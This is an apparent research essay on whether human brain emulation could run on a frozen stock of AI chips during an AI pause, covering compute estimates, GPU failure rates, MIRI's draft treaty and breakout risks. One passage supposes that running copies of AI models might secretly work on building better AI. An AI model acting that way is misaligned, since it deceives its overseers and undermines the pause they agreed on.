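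Finding those rules could also take a lot of computing. The memo describes a simulation of one chemical pathway in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse forms. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about 2,400 processor-core hours. From this, the memo estimates that simulating one spine long enough to study learning would take 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. A million such simulations would occupy all the world's AI chips for between six weeks and twelve years. Laboratory experiments on living neurons would be far cheaper, at perhaps $30–100 per measurement, but nobody knows how many measurements it would take to find the rules.

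Emulating small animals could narrow the range of possible answers without better chips. A single modern AI chip can run a roundworm's or a fruit fly's brain at the detailed level used in the 2025 report. If a fly emulation with five compartments per neuron behaved and learned like a real fly, that would be good evidence that a human emulation could fit on today's hardware.

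## Could a frozen stock of chips support emulation through a pause of decades?

A frozen stock of chips could probably support emulation for 30 years if factories replaced the chips that wore out. One human emulation would need roughly 600 to 2,000 replacement chips a year. If governments banned all new chips, the outcome would depend on how often chips fail when they are 20 or 30 years old, which nobody has measured. Researchers would also need computing to develop an emulation, and one method could use more than the world has to spare.

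### The computing needed to develop an emulation

The estimate of 20,000 H100s per emulation covers only running a finished model. Researchers must first fit the model's settings to recordings of real neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave out the computing power this takes because it varies so much. Modellers used to adjust the settings by hand. Later they turned to genetic algorithms, which try many combinations, keep the best and vary them again. Some newer simulators can calculate which way to change each setting, much as AI training does.

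All these methods run the model over and over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fitting a human model took 1,000 trial runs. Each run covers an hour of brain activity and takes three times as much computation as an ordinary run, because the program also has to work out how to change the settings. A set of 20,000 chips running the model at human speed would finish in about four months. If fitting took a million trial runs, the same chips would need over 340 years.

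Researchers could avoid much of this by doing most of the fitting on small animals and predicting the human model's settings from a scan. A five-compartment mouse model with long-term learning should need only about 45 H100s.

Extra chips also can't make up for missing recordings. Models with quite different settings can produce similar activity, so a model can match its data and still be wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis of models that learn a roundworm's brain activity from data alone. To predict that activity well, the models would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

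The rules for long-term learning could take far more computing, because they depend on chemistry inside the cell. The LessWrong memo estimates that simulating a dendritic spine molecule by molecule would take 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP for just one type of neuron receiving one pattern of signals. The estimate extrapolates from a ten-second simulation, allowing for 100 to 1,000 times as much simulated time and 10 to 100 times as much chemistry.

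Nobody knows how many cases researchers would need. If the world's AI chips are equivalent to 40 million H100s, they can do about 8.5 × 10^28 FLOP of general arithmetic in a year at full speed. The first two columns below come from the memo, and the times are calculated from that total.

| Simulated cases | FLOP needed | Time on all the world's AI chips | Time on 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^26–10^28 | 10 hours to 6 weeks | 6 weeks to 12 years |
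| 100,000 | 10^27–10^29 | 4 days to 14 months | 14 months to 120 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10^28–10^30 | 6 weeks to 12 years | 12 to 1,200 years |

The memo also gives the same work in chip-hours, and using those figures would cut every time in the table to about a quarter. Even then, a million cases could take about 300 years on 1% of the world's chips. Under a freeze, researchers couldn't wait for better chips to shorten this, so they would need better algorithms, such as programs that track groups of molecules instead of individual ones.

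Laboratory experiments are the main alternative. Researchers would grow human neurons from stem cells, let them mature for one to three months, and stimulate them. They would then preserve the cells at a chosen moment, stain them and examine them under a microscope. The memo puts the cost at $30–100 per measurement, compared with $20,000 to $2 million for each simulated case. A million measurements in a year would take about 60 microscopes, five automated systems for growing cells and $100 million. A hundred million measurements would take about 6,000 microscopes and $5–10 billion.

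A chip freeze would hardly affect this work, which relies on incubators, robots, microscopes and chemicals. A long pause would even make it easier to organise, because a hundred million measurements spread over 30 years would need only about 200 microscopes.

The experiments also have weaknesses. Neurons in a dish may not learn as they do in a living brain, and each measurement destroys the cell, so it captures only a single moment. A simulation records every molecule throughout, so the memo's guess is that researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than experiments. That would narrow the cost gap but probably not close it. According to the memo, learning rules probably differ much less between people than wiring does, so the field might have to pay most of this cost only once.

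Processing a human brain scan would take up to 100 exabytes of storage, depending on compression, but according to the memo, the computing needed to trace the neurons is unlikely to hold a project back.

### How long do AI chips last?

People often say AI chips last one to three years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives that range and cites an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the architect's remark to a screenshot posted by an anonymous investor. The screenshot seems to come from a company that pays industry insiders for interviews, which gives them a reason to sound more certain than they are. Epoch AI thinks a typical lifespan is three to six years, and Nvidia defends a figure of four to six, according to Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*.

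These estimates reflect both chips that break and working chips that owners replace with better ones, such as Nvidia's GB200, which runs AI models four to five times as fast as the H100. Under a freeze, only the breakages would matter much.

The failure rate of 9% a year, used earlier for the imaginary country with 1,000 H100s, is probably too high for permanent losses, because a chip that interrupts a training run may work again after a restart. The rate comes from 54 days in which Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, reports 148 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs and 72 caused by their memory, which is equivalent to about nine interruptions a year per 100 chips.

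*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. The least reliable part of the GPUs was a small helper processor. When it failed, staff had to reboot the machine, which in one case took 23 hours, but they didn't have to throw the chip away.

Memory ran more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware, which is good for emulation. These chips also have spare rows of memory that take over from faulty ones, but the spares can run out, and Delta's staff replace chips on which this keeps happening.

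Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019, provides better evidence about permanent failures. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, found that 4,220 of 19,319 older GPUs developed one of two serious faults that often led to replacement. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, put the combined running time of all Titan's GPUs at over 100,000 GPU-years. Dividing the 4,220 failures by this total gives a rate of roughly 4% a year. The true rate for the older GPUs was somewhat higher, because the total also includes newer ones, few of which failed.

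Cooling made a large difference. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) notes that a GPU's position inside its cabinet can affect how long it lasts. In Titan, cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and Goedecke points out that GPUs there survived better than those at the top. Over 95% of GPUs in the bottom third of each cabinet lasted three years. After six years, over 90% of those in the coolest positions still worked, but only a little over 60% of those in the warmest did. The yearly loss was under 2% in the coolest positions and about 8% in the warmest.

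Some old chips have kept working well. Google has said it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full load. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster built from 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a chip released in 2018, that ran for a year. The team tested the chips first, rejected the weak ones and added 10% more GPUs to cover failures, so an ordinary stock of old chips would probably do worse. A long-lived emulation would also need a supply of power units, circuit boards and cables.

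At the other extreme, hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed at a rate of 2–5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper about recovering from such failures. If all the failures were permanent, IBM would lose between a fifth and nearly half of its hardware every year. Many were repairable, but only by the vendor. Wear would therefore be less of a problem than the failure rate suggests, as long as the vendor was still in business and had parts.

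Failures also tend to be concentrated in a few bad machines. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that Meta's engineers found 40 "lemon" machines across two clusters. Removing them cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%.

### Thirty years without new chips

Permanent losses of 3% to 7% a year seem reasonable for well-run data centers. The next table applies these rates to a stock of 40 million H100s after production stops completely. The third row uses Meta's 9%. The last row uses an invented pattern to show what ageing could do, with 3% of chips failing in the first year, 4% in the second, and so on up to 32% in the thirtieth.

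| Yearly losses | Chips left after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Emulations after 30 years, using every chip | Using 1% of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29 million | 22 million | 16 million | 800 | 8 |
| 7% | 19 million | 9.4 million | 4.5 million | 225 | 2 |
| 9% | 16 million | 6.1 million | 2.4 million | 120 | 1 |
| 3%, rising by one point a year | 18 million | 2.7 million | 105,000 | 5 | 0 |

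If chips fail at a constant rate, the world could still run a few human emulations after 30 years on a small share of its chips. The first and last rows start with the same failure rate, but in the last row the rate rises as chips age, which leaves about 1/150 as many chips. Titan ran for less than seven years, and Google's old TPUs had reached only eight, so there is no good evidence for which row is right.

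An emulation also needs thousands of chips to work at the same time. Meta's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions of all kinds in 54 days. At that rate, an emulation on 20,000 chips would stop nine or ten times a day. Its operators would have to save its state often and keep spare machines ready. For a different kind of workload, Cui and colleagues estimate that operators need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures. With 20% extra, each emulation would need 24,000 chips, and the number of emulations in the second row would fall from 225 to about 190.

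A government that wanted emulation to survive a production halt could stockpile chips at the start. To have 20,000 working after 30 years, it would need about 50,000 if 3% failed each year, or 176,000 if 7% did. At $26,000 per chip, the smaller stockpile would cost $1.3 billion and the larger $4.6 billion, which a large state could afford. If chips aged as in the last row, it would need 7.6 million, costing almost $200 billion.

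Keeping the reserve switched off might help, since heat causes much of the damage, but it wouldn't prevent every kind of failure. Many of Titan's GPUs failed because resistors on their circuit boards corroded, and corrosion can continue in storage. A sensible reserve would therefore need controlled air and regular testing, and perhaps chips from several manufacturers.

### Replacing chips with the same technology

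Replacing failed chips makes ageing much less of a threat. To keep 40 million chips working, factories would have to make 1.2 million a year if 3% failed each year, and 2.8 million if 7% did. If chips aged as in the table's last row, they would last about ten years on average, and factories would have to make about 4 million a year in the long run. Even that is less than a fifth of the memo's forecast for growth in the world's stock in 2026, which was 22 million H100-equivalents.

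A single emulation would need 600 to 2,000 replacement chips a year, costing $16–52 million. This is the strongest reason to expect that emulation could survive a technology freeze or a production cap. Keeping the same design would also help, because new chips would fit the old circuit boards and run the old software.

Titan depended heavily on replacements. It held 18,688 GPUs at a time but used more than 30,000 over its lifetime. Ostrouchov and colleagues describe three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one on their circuit boards. A frozen world stock would consist largely of a few Nvidia models, so a hidden defect in one model could disable millions of chips within a few years, and if production had stopped, nobody could order new ones.

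A long halt would also erode the ability to make chips. Factories would scrap or convert their machines, and suppliers would look for other customers. An engineer who was 35 when the halt began would be 65 after 30 years, and few younger people would have made an AI chip. If rebuilding the industry took ten years, losses of 7% a year would remove about half of the remaining stock in that time.

Some chipmaking skills would survive, since factories could keep making phone processors with similar methods. High-bandwidth memory is a bigger worry. It has few uses outside AI and supercomputing, so companies might stop making it and forget how to package it with processors. Human emulations need this memory even more than they need fast arithmetic. A small licensed production line would preserve both the chip supply and the skills, but a strict halt would not allow one.

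### Getting more from the same chips

Better software could make up for some of the hardware progress that a freeze would prevent. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, chips' peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 240-fold in ten years, memory bandwidth 10-fold and connection speed 5-fold. Brain models spend most of their time moving data, so software that made them five to ten times faster would replace about a decade of hardware progress.

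Gains of that size look possible. The large simulations run so far used only 1–2% of their machines' theoretical speed. Most neuroscientists still use one GPU or a small cluster, and their software rarely supports event-driven simulation. Feng and colleagues sped up their human-scale program on LineShine considerably just by changing how it sent messages.

Cao and colleagues did something similar with old chips. They ran a large language model on V100s, giving each GPU at least one layer of the model and using ordinary processors to pass results between the GPUs so that the GPUs didn't have to wait. For each dollar spent on GPUs, their cluster produced text about 50% faster than second-hand H100s, although it used far more electricity. A brain model couldn't use the same layout because signals constantly go back and forth between its parts, but it could still send messages while the GPUs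 worked on something else.

Not all of these gains would reduce the number of chips per emulation. The estimate of 20,000 already assumes event-driven software, 16-bit numbers and some pruning, so programmers would first have to make those work. Without pruning, and with learning data kept at 32 bits, each emulation would need about 56,000 chips. After a 30-year halt with 7% yearly losses, the world could then run about 80 emulations instead of 225. Event-driven methods also save less when neurons fire often, because the program has more signals to track.

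Memory capacity is harder to replace with clever programming. The American supercomputer El Capitan has about 540 times as much memory as Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004. The main way to reduce the memory an emulation needs is to prune its weakest synapses. If researchers could delete the weakest 90%, an emulation might fit on about 12,500 chips, and the stock could run about 360 emulations instead of 225. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after this, but researchers could test it with today's chips by pruning a working model of a fly or mouse brain and checking whether the simulated animal still behaved normally and remembered what it had learned.

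The memo also considers training a smaller neural network to copy an emulation. The copy might match the next few seconds of behaviour but, according to the memo, probably wouldn't stay faithful for months or years. A network that matched only what the person said and did would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, so it might not serve the purpose people wanted an emulation for.

Running an emulation more slowly reduces the arithmetic needed per second but not the memory. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory could just about hold a five-compartment human emulation with learning, even without pruning or 16-bit numbers. A smaller project would have to keep most of its synapses in ordinary memory, which is likely to stay in production for phones and laptops. Nvidia rates the H100's link to ordinary memory at 128 gigabytes per second, about 26 times slower than the chip's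 own high-bandwidth memory. With 2,000 chips instead of 20,000, an emulation limited by that link would run roughly 90 to 260 times slower than a living brain.

At that speed, the emulated person would experience between six weeks and four months over a 30-year pause. That would be enough to check whether the model worked, and perhaps to study how memories form, but it wouldn't be much use to anyone hoping that emulated scientists would make AI safe before the pause ended.

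Running fewer copies at once is easier. A stopped emulation needs only storage, so ten different people could share one set of 20,000 chips, each running one day in ten. Their saved states would take about 20 petabytes, at the memo's central figure of 2 petabytes each. Together they would do no more thinking than one person running continuously, but they could draw on ten people's knowledge and judgment.

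## Would letting emulation use existing chips weaken the pause?

Letting emulation researchers use existing chips would weaken a pause very little, as long as those chips would otherwise have been running AI. This is the smallest exemption that could help human emulation. Researchers would get permission to use some of the chips already held at monitored sites, but factories would make no extra chips and the exemption wouldn't make computing cheaper. A country could abandon the pause and switch the chips to training AI, but chips that run permitted AI services carry much the same danger. The exemption would weaken the pause far more if governments would otherwise have destroyed the chips.

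### Room in the treaty

MIRI's draft treaty doesn't mention brain emulation, so how the treaty would treat it depends largely on whether it counts as AI. Scher and colleagues expect monitored data centers to keep doing non-AI work and running old AI models. A brain model that counted as ordinary scientific computing could run there without special permission.

A human emulation would probably count as AI, though. Article II defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, among other things, and a working emulation would do all three. Scher and colleagues admit the definition may be too broad, but the examples they want to exclude are spellcheckers and image recognition.

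The limits on training might then apply. The treaty defines training as any process that optimises an AI's parameters with "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Fitting a brain model to recordings matches that description. Running a finished emulation might also match it, because an emulation with long-term memory keeps adjusting its synapses. The five-compartment human model with learning and event-driven updates does about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, it would take a little over two hours to pass 10^22 FLOP, where training needs approval, and about ten days to pass 10^24 FLOP, where the treaty bans training. Fitting the model could take more computation. The earlier invented example of 1,000 trial runs comes to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

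The fourth paragraph of Article IV offers a way around this by letting the treaty's technical body approve exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. An exception can cover supervised training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It could also help smaller projects, since runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may otherwise use only methods on an approved list. That list would start with the major known AI methods, so it might not include tools for fitting brain models.

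A model of a diseased brain region might pass as medical technology. A whole human emulation would be harder to fit under these exceptions, which MIRI's summary describes as serving "narrow safety or medical purposes", because a human mind has general abilities. Emulation would more likely have to qualify as an activity the Director-General considers safe, and either the United States or China could veto that.

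Emulation might need more than permission to use the chips, because Article VIII also restricts research into kinds of AI "beyond machine learning", which could easily describe emulation. It exempts research on specific applications, including scientific discovery, but only if the work doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. The technical body could classify emulation research as controlled, which would let it continue under monitoring, or as banned. Supporters of emulation would therefore want written permission for both the chips and the research before the treaty took effect.

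### Why computing wouldn't get cheaper

This exemption adds users without adding chips. Nobody else can rent the chip time that an emulation uses, so the price for other users should rise.

The rise in chip prices would be small. One emulation would take 20,000 of the world's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents. If buyers again value the whole stock of chips at a fixed total, that would raise the price of the rest by about 0.05%, or $13 on a $26,000 chip. Twenty emulations would raise it by 1%, or about $260, and two hundred, using a tenth of the world's chips, by 11%, or about $2,900. The increases would be larger if other users couldn't easily cut back. Anyone buying chips for a secret training run would also pay the higher price.

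At the start of a pause, the effect might be even smaller, because a ban on large training runs would free up many chips. A commenter on a post by MIRI's governance team worried that drug cartels could collect the many chips that would lose their legal use. The post's author replied that people could still run today's models, so there would be a "strong legal market for GPUs", though weaker than today's. Emulation would add a little to that market and give owners another reason to keep their chips at monitored sites.

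The exemption could still make computing cheaper in two ways. If factories could respond to higher prices, emulation's demand would lead them to make more chips, so the argument holds only if production is limited. And if governments supplied chips to emulation projects at much less than the market price, people might pose as emulation researchers to get cheap computing. Governments could avoid this by charging the market price and funding emulation through research grants.

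### How quickly the chips could train AI

Suppose that AI training uses 40% of an H100's 990 trillion FLOP/s for multiplying grids of 16-bit numbers. The chips for one emulation could then do:

- 20,000 chips × 990 trillion FLOP/s × 0.4 = 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The table shows how long training runs would take at that rate. The lower rows assume that larger clusters lose no efficiency.

| Chips | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
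|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (one emulation) | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 4.8 months |
| 200,000 (ten emulations) | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours | 15 days |
| 400,000 (twenty emulations) | 11 minutes | 1.8 hours | 7 days |

Scher and colleagues assume faster computation in their own calculations, with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. At that rate, one emulation's chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours and 10^26 in 58 days.

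In under five months, then, a country could do a training run a hundred times as large as the treaty allows. To go much further, it would need more chips or better algorithms, because a run of 10^27 FLOP would take the same chips about four years.

The most immediate danger is further training of AI models that already exist. The treaty sets a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models made before it took effect, and the chips running one emulation could exceed that in an afternoon. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models, as of mid-2025, that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and they expect developers to have released many of them openly by the time a treaty starts. They think governments could stop people from heavily modifying those models, but not from using them.

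While the treaty held, inspectors would have to make sure the chips were running brain models and not training AI. The larger risk comes when a country leaves. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the country must hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or disable them permanently. A country that complied would leave with no emulation chips, but one that stopped cooperating on the day it gave notice could finish two 10^26 FLOP runs before the year was up, unless somebody stopped it.

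Scher and colleagues mention several stronger safeguards that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or countries could put important clusters in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the treaty. The last option would suit emulation, since researchers can use a data center remotely.

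A shut-off switch is more awkward, because turning off a cluster that runs an emulated person might end or suspend that person's life, rather than just interrupt a service as it would with a chatbot. Other governments might hesitate to use it, and a country planning to cheat could count on that. Storing recent copies of the emulation abroad would make the decision easier, because the person could later resume on other chips.

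### Chips that run AI pose the same risk

If the 20,000 chips weren't running an emulation, they would probably be running AI services, and their owners could convert them to training just as easily. Under MIRI's treaty, tens of millions of chips would stay in use, and one emulation would use about 0.05% of them.

Chips that inspectors never find are a bigger problem. MIRI's post gives a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, then gradually wear out. The upper figure is 25 times what one emulation needs.

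*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how growth in total computing affects a pause between two rival countries, one of them six months ahead. If the country that is behind secretly restarts its AI programme on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. Because the model assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, close to the recent rate, a programme that restarts after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that restarts after two years needs 5.7.

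The other country has less and less time to notice and respond, so deterring a breach takes increasing monitoring. In Gan's main example, from about month 19 the monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth to either side, so the two countries would no longer agree to the pause. If capacity doubled every three months, that would happen at about month 11. Gan chose the values and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts.

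Gan doesn't discuss emulation, but in Gan's model the time to respond shrinks because the amount of computing grows. With a fixed stock of computing, that time would stop shrinking, and moving chips from another permitted use to emulation wouldn't make it shrink again.

The location of the chips could still matter. In the same model, a rival that is six months behind but has as much computing as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. One emulation's chips would hardly change the balance between the United States and China, which both have millions. But a country with 5,000 chips that got another 20,000 for emulation would have five times as much computing. If research speeds up with the square root of computing, as Gan assumes, that country could do AI research about 2.2 times as fast. Emulation clusters would therefore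 add less risk in countries that already have many chips.

Emulation also needs faster connections between chips than ordinary AI services do. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the methods of 2025, a data center with slow cables between its chips could run AI models but not train them. An emulation's chips constantly exchange signals, so slow cables would cripple it. If only emulation sites kept fast cables, a country leaving the treaty would turn to those sites first. Some intermediate speed might be enough for a brain model but too slow for efficient training. Engineers could test this before a pause began.

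Disabling the chips' matrix-multiplication circuits at emulation sites might be a better safeguard, because AI services depend on these circuits and brain models barely use them. If the technical body's power to slow chips allowed this, each chip's remaining 16-bit speed would be about 134 trillion FLOP/s, and a 10^26 FLOP run on 20,000 chips would take about three years instead of five months. A country that left the treaty might be able to turn the circuits back on, so disabling them would need to be hard to reverse.

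Emulation might be a safer use of the chips than AI while the pause lasts. Using 20,000 chips to run an emulation would add one person thinking at normal speed. If each running copy of a strong AI model needs 8 to 16 chips, the same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies, and some of those might secretly work on better AI. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. AI companies have since handed more of their research to AI, so that judgement looks less reliable now.

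### Keep the chips or dismantle them?

All this assumes that most chips stay in use. Scher and colleagues defend keeping them in use mainly because they are useful. People could go on using AI services like today's version of ChatGPT, and a treaty that allowed this would be easier to agree on.

Keeping chips would also give countries a reason to join. Only members could own large clusters or buy chips from other members, and in return they would accept inspections. Scher and colleagues compare this to nuclear power, where countries without nuclear weapons may have nuclear materials and facilities if they let inspectors confirm that the use is peaceful. They acknowledge that a country could quickly break out of the agreement using chips it already had, and that their draft may not strike the best balance.

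*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay from April 2026, argues the opposite and proposes getting rid of both advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in unaccounted-for chips. Because few countries host the main parts of the supply chain, a handful of governments could shut it down.

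The essay's main argument is about freedom. If dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper, governments may end up watching everyone to prevent it, or may panic after a disaster and bomb data centers. Without the chips, governments might need to watch only the people who know how to make them. According to the essay, this gets harder every year as chips and chipmaking skills spread.

Others want to remove only some existing chips. A guest on Democracy Now! in August 2026 called for an end to building AI chips and data centers, and for "getting rid of or taking offline some of the chips we already have".

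Breakout time is how long a country that abandons the pause would need to build dangerous AI. Dismantling existing chips would lengthen it to the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest, but only if governments found nearly all of them. MIRI's author expects inspectors to miss 10,000 to 500,000 chips, which would also escape destruction. If someone could gather 10,000 of these in one place and run them undetected, a 10^26 FLOP run would take less than ten months. Paying people to hand in chips should reduce the number that stay hidden, but a destruction programme would also give owners a stronger reason to hide them.

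The essay suggests that consumers would mainly lose AI itself, since phones and laptops haven't improved much recently. It doesn't cover emulation, which would lose its best hardware. Researchers who wanted to emulate a human brain would have to wait until somebody rebuilt the industry, or try to do it on ordinary processors.

Exempting human emulation would undo most of what dismantling achieved. If governments destroyed every other AI chip they could find, the 20,000 they kept for one emulation could be the most powerful AI cluster in the world. Whoever controlled it could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in five months, while everyone else might need a decade.

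Animal emulation would be much less of a problem. The roughly 45 H100s needed for a mouse model would take almost two years to perform 10^24 FLOP and about 180 years to perform 10^26. Governments that wanted to dismantle nearly all existing chips could therefore still let researchers test whether emulation works on small brains.

The added risk therefore depends on what would happen to the chips without an exemption. The table is based on an exemption that covers one human emulation and does not restrict the chips' arithmetic.

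| What would otherwise happen to the 20,000 chips | Time to a 10^26 FLOP run without the exemption | Time with it |
|---|---|---|
| They run AI services with fast connections | About 5 months | About 5 months |
| They run AI services with slow connections | About 5 months, plus time to replace the cables | About 5 months |
| They sit switched off at a monitored site | About 5 months, plus time to restart them | About 5 months |
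| Governments destroy them, along with other chips and the factories | Perhaps a decade or more, if few chips stay hidden | About 5 months |

If governments remove only part of the world's chip stock, exempting emulation adds computing power that a country could turn against the pause only if governments keep extra chips for emulation. Suppose they decide to keep 20 million chips. The exemption adds nothing if emulation has to share those chips with other users, but it adds 20,000 chips if governments keep that many more for emulation.

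## Would making new chips for emulation restart the fall in computing costs?

New chips for emulation would barely lower the cost of AI computing if factories made a limited number of today's designs. Letting manufacturing improve again for emulation would restart the fall in costs. The effect of hardware built specially for brain models is harder to predict. Engineers could design a chip that suits emulation and is poor at AI, but one of the leading makers of brain-simulation chips has just turned to AI. A slow emulation might not need an exemption from the freeze, because ordinary servers could run it.

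Producing new chips for emulation could make AI computing cheaper in four ways. Factories could get better with practice. Orders for emulation chips could pay for factories and memory plants that AI also uses. Designs could carry over to AI chips. And someone could convert the extra chips to AI use.

### More of today's chips

The smallest exemption would let factories replace worn-out chips and make a limited number of extra ones, all with today's technology. MIRI's draft treaty already comes close to this, because its optional production cap would leave room for replacements and some growth in approved uses. Emulation would only have to be added to those uses.

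If governments allowed enough new chips for 100 human emulations, at 20,000 H100s each, factories would need to make 2 million chips. The world's stock is forecast to grow by about 22 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and at that pace factories could make them in about five weeks. The new chips would add 5% to a stock of 40 million.

Practice lowers costs according to a rule of thumb called the experience curve, in which the cost of making one more unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total output to date doubles. If the percentage is r and output doubles d times, the new cost is the old cost × (1 − r)^d. Gwern cites Nagy and others (2013), who found this pattern in about 60 technologies, and notes that it also appears in Korean chip production. Some of the improvement comes from running factories better. An industry analyst quoted by Gwern said that chip factories in 2003 cost about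 as much as in the late 1990s but produced more. Their throughput had risen from 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s to 40 or 50.

Nobody has measured the percentage for AI chips under a freeze, so the table shows results for 10% and 20%. It starts from 40 million chips made so far.

| What factories make | Extra chips | Fall in production cost at 10% per doubling | At 20% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
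| Chips for 100 emulations | 2 million | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Replacements for the world's stock over 30 years, 3% failing each year | 36 million | 9% | 19% |
| The same, 7% failing each year | 84 million | 16% | 31% |
| Output at the 2026 rate for 30 years | 660 million | 35% | 60% |

The price of AI computing currently falls by about a third every year. Even on the higher assumption, 30 years of replacing all the world's chips would lower the price by less than the current trend does in one year, and the order for emulation would hardly lower it at all. The actual savings are probably even smaller, because processors account for only a small part of an AI chip's cost.

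Spare factory capacity is a bigger concern. A factory that made 2 million emulation chips in one year could make 2 million AI chips the next year if its government left the treaty. Spreading the order over 20 years would reduce this risk. The production line would then make 100,000 new chips a year. If 7% of the chips in use failed each year, it would also make replacements, rising to at most 140,000 a year by the end. A government that seized the line would get at most about 240,000 chips in the first year, or 0.6% of today's stock.

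A production line that small would be expensive. If it needed its own $20 billion factory, construction alone would add about $6,000 to the cost of each chip made over those 20 years. An emulation project could probably afford that, since an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025. Making the chips in a factory that also makes phone processors would be cheaper, but inspectors would have more to watch.

The order would also need about 160 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory. While memory is scarce, the extra demand would make AI chips more expensive. If memory companies responded by building more plants, those plants could later supply memory for AI chips, so a cap on processors would need a matching cap on this kind of memory.

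The most serious danger is that someone converts the chips to AI training. At 40% of their theoretical speed for 16-bit matrix multiplication, 2 million H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 35 hours. The chips for one emulation would take almost five months. If the chips were instead sold on the open market, and buyers valued the whole stock at the same total as before, the price of an H100 would fall by about 5%.

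Governments should therefore set the allowance as a number of chips rather than a growth rate, because growth compounds. Expansion of 2% a year would add 32 million chips to a stock of 40 million over 30 years, enough for 1,600 emulations or a great deal of AI.

### Can a chip suit emulation but not AI?

An emulation needs a lot of memory and moderately fast arithmetic, while AI training needs very fast arithmetic on large grids of numbers. The ratio of a machine's speed to its memory shows how different these needs are. The table uses the earlier estimates for a five-compartment emulation with learning and event-driven updates.

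| | Operations per second for each byte of memory |
|---|---|
| Human emulation at normal speed | about 220 |
| The same, with 16-bit numbers and some pruning | about 600 |
| H100, general arithmetic | about 840 |
| H100, multiplying grids of 16-bit numbers | about 12,400 |

The H100 suits emulation fairly well for general arithmetic. Its matrix circuits run AI about 15 times as fast, but brain models mostly can't use this extra speed. A chip designed for emulation could leave these circuits out and use the space for memory or for sending signals.

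Chips made for emulation would still be of some use for AI. An emulation running at normal speed needs about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s of general arithmetic. If a machine had only that much and AI training could use 40% of it, a 10^24 FLOP run would take 24 days and a 10^26 FLOP run would take 6.6 years. This is much slower than 20,000 H100s, which would take 35 hours and five months respectively. But a government with 100 such machines could finish the larger run in 24 days.

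Engineers could restrict the chip further by building the neuron equations into its circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues mention Anton 3, a supercomputer built to simulate molecules, which is a precedent for designing a large machine around one scientific problem. But nobody knows which equations an emulation needs, so fixed circuits make more sense after a mouse emulation has worked. If biologists later found a better rule for learning, a chip with fixed equations might not be able to run it, and under a freeze its owners might wait a long time for a replacement.

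Another option is to limit the precision of a chip's arithmetic, which Article VII of MIRI's treaty would let inspectors do to tell AI from other work. AI training runs fastest with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. An emulation could store most of its data in 16 bits to save memory but calculate in 32 bits, so a chip that did only 32-bit arithmetic could still run it. People could also train AI on that chip, but more slowly.

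The treaty's rules on AI chips might also cover chips made for emulation. Scher and colleagues include hardware that could be effectively repurposed for AI in those rules, and they say no clear line separates AI chips from others. A designer who wanted an exemption would probably have to show how badly the chip trains a standard AI model.

### What brain-inspired chips can do now

Several groups already make neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of neurons and compute mostly when a signal arrives. So far these chips have run much simpler models than a five-compartment emulation.

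IBM's TrueNorth chip from 2014 holds 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with about 2,000 in a human brain.

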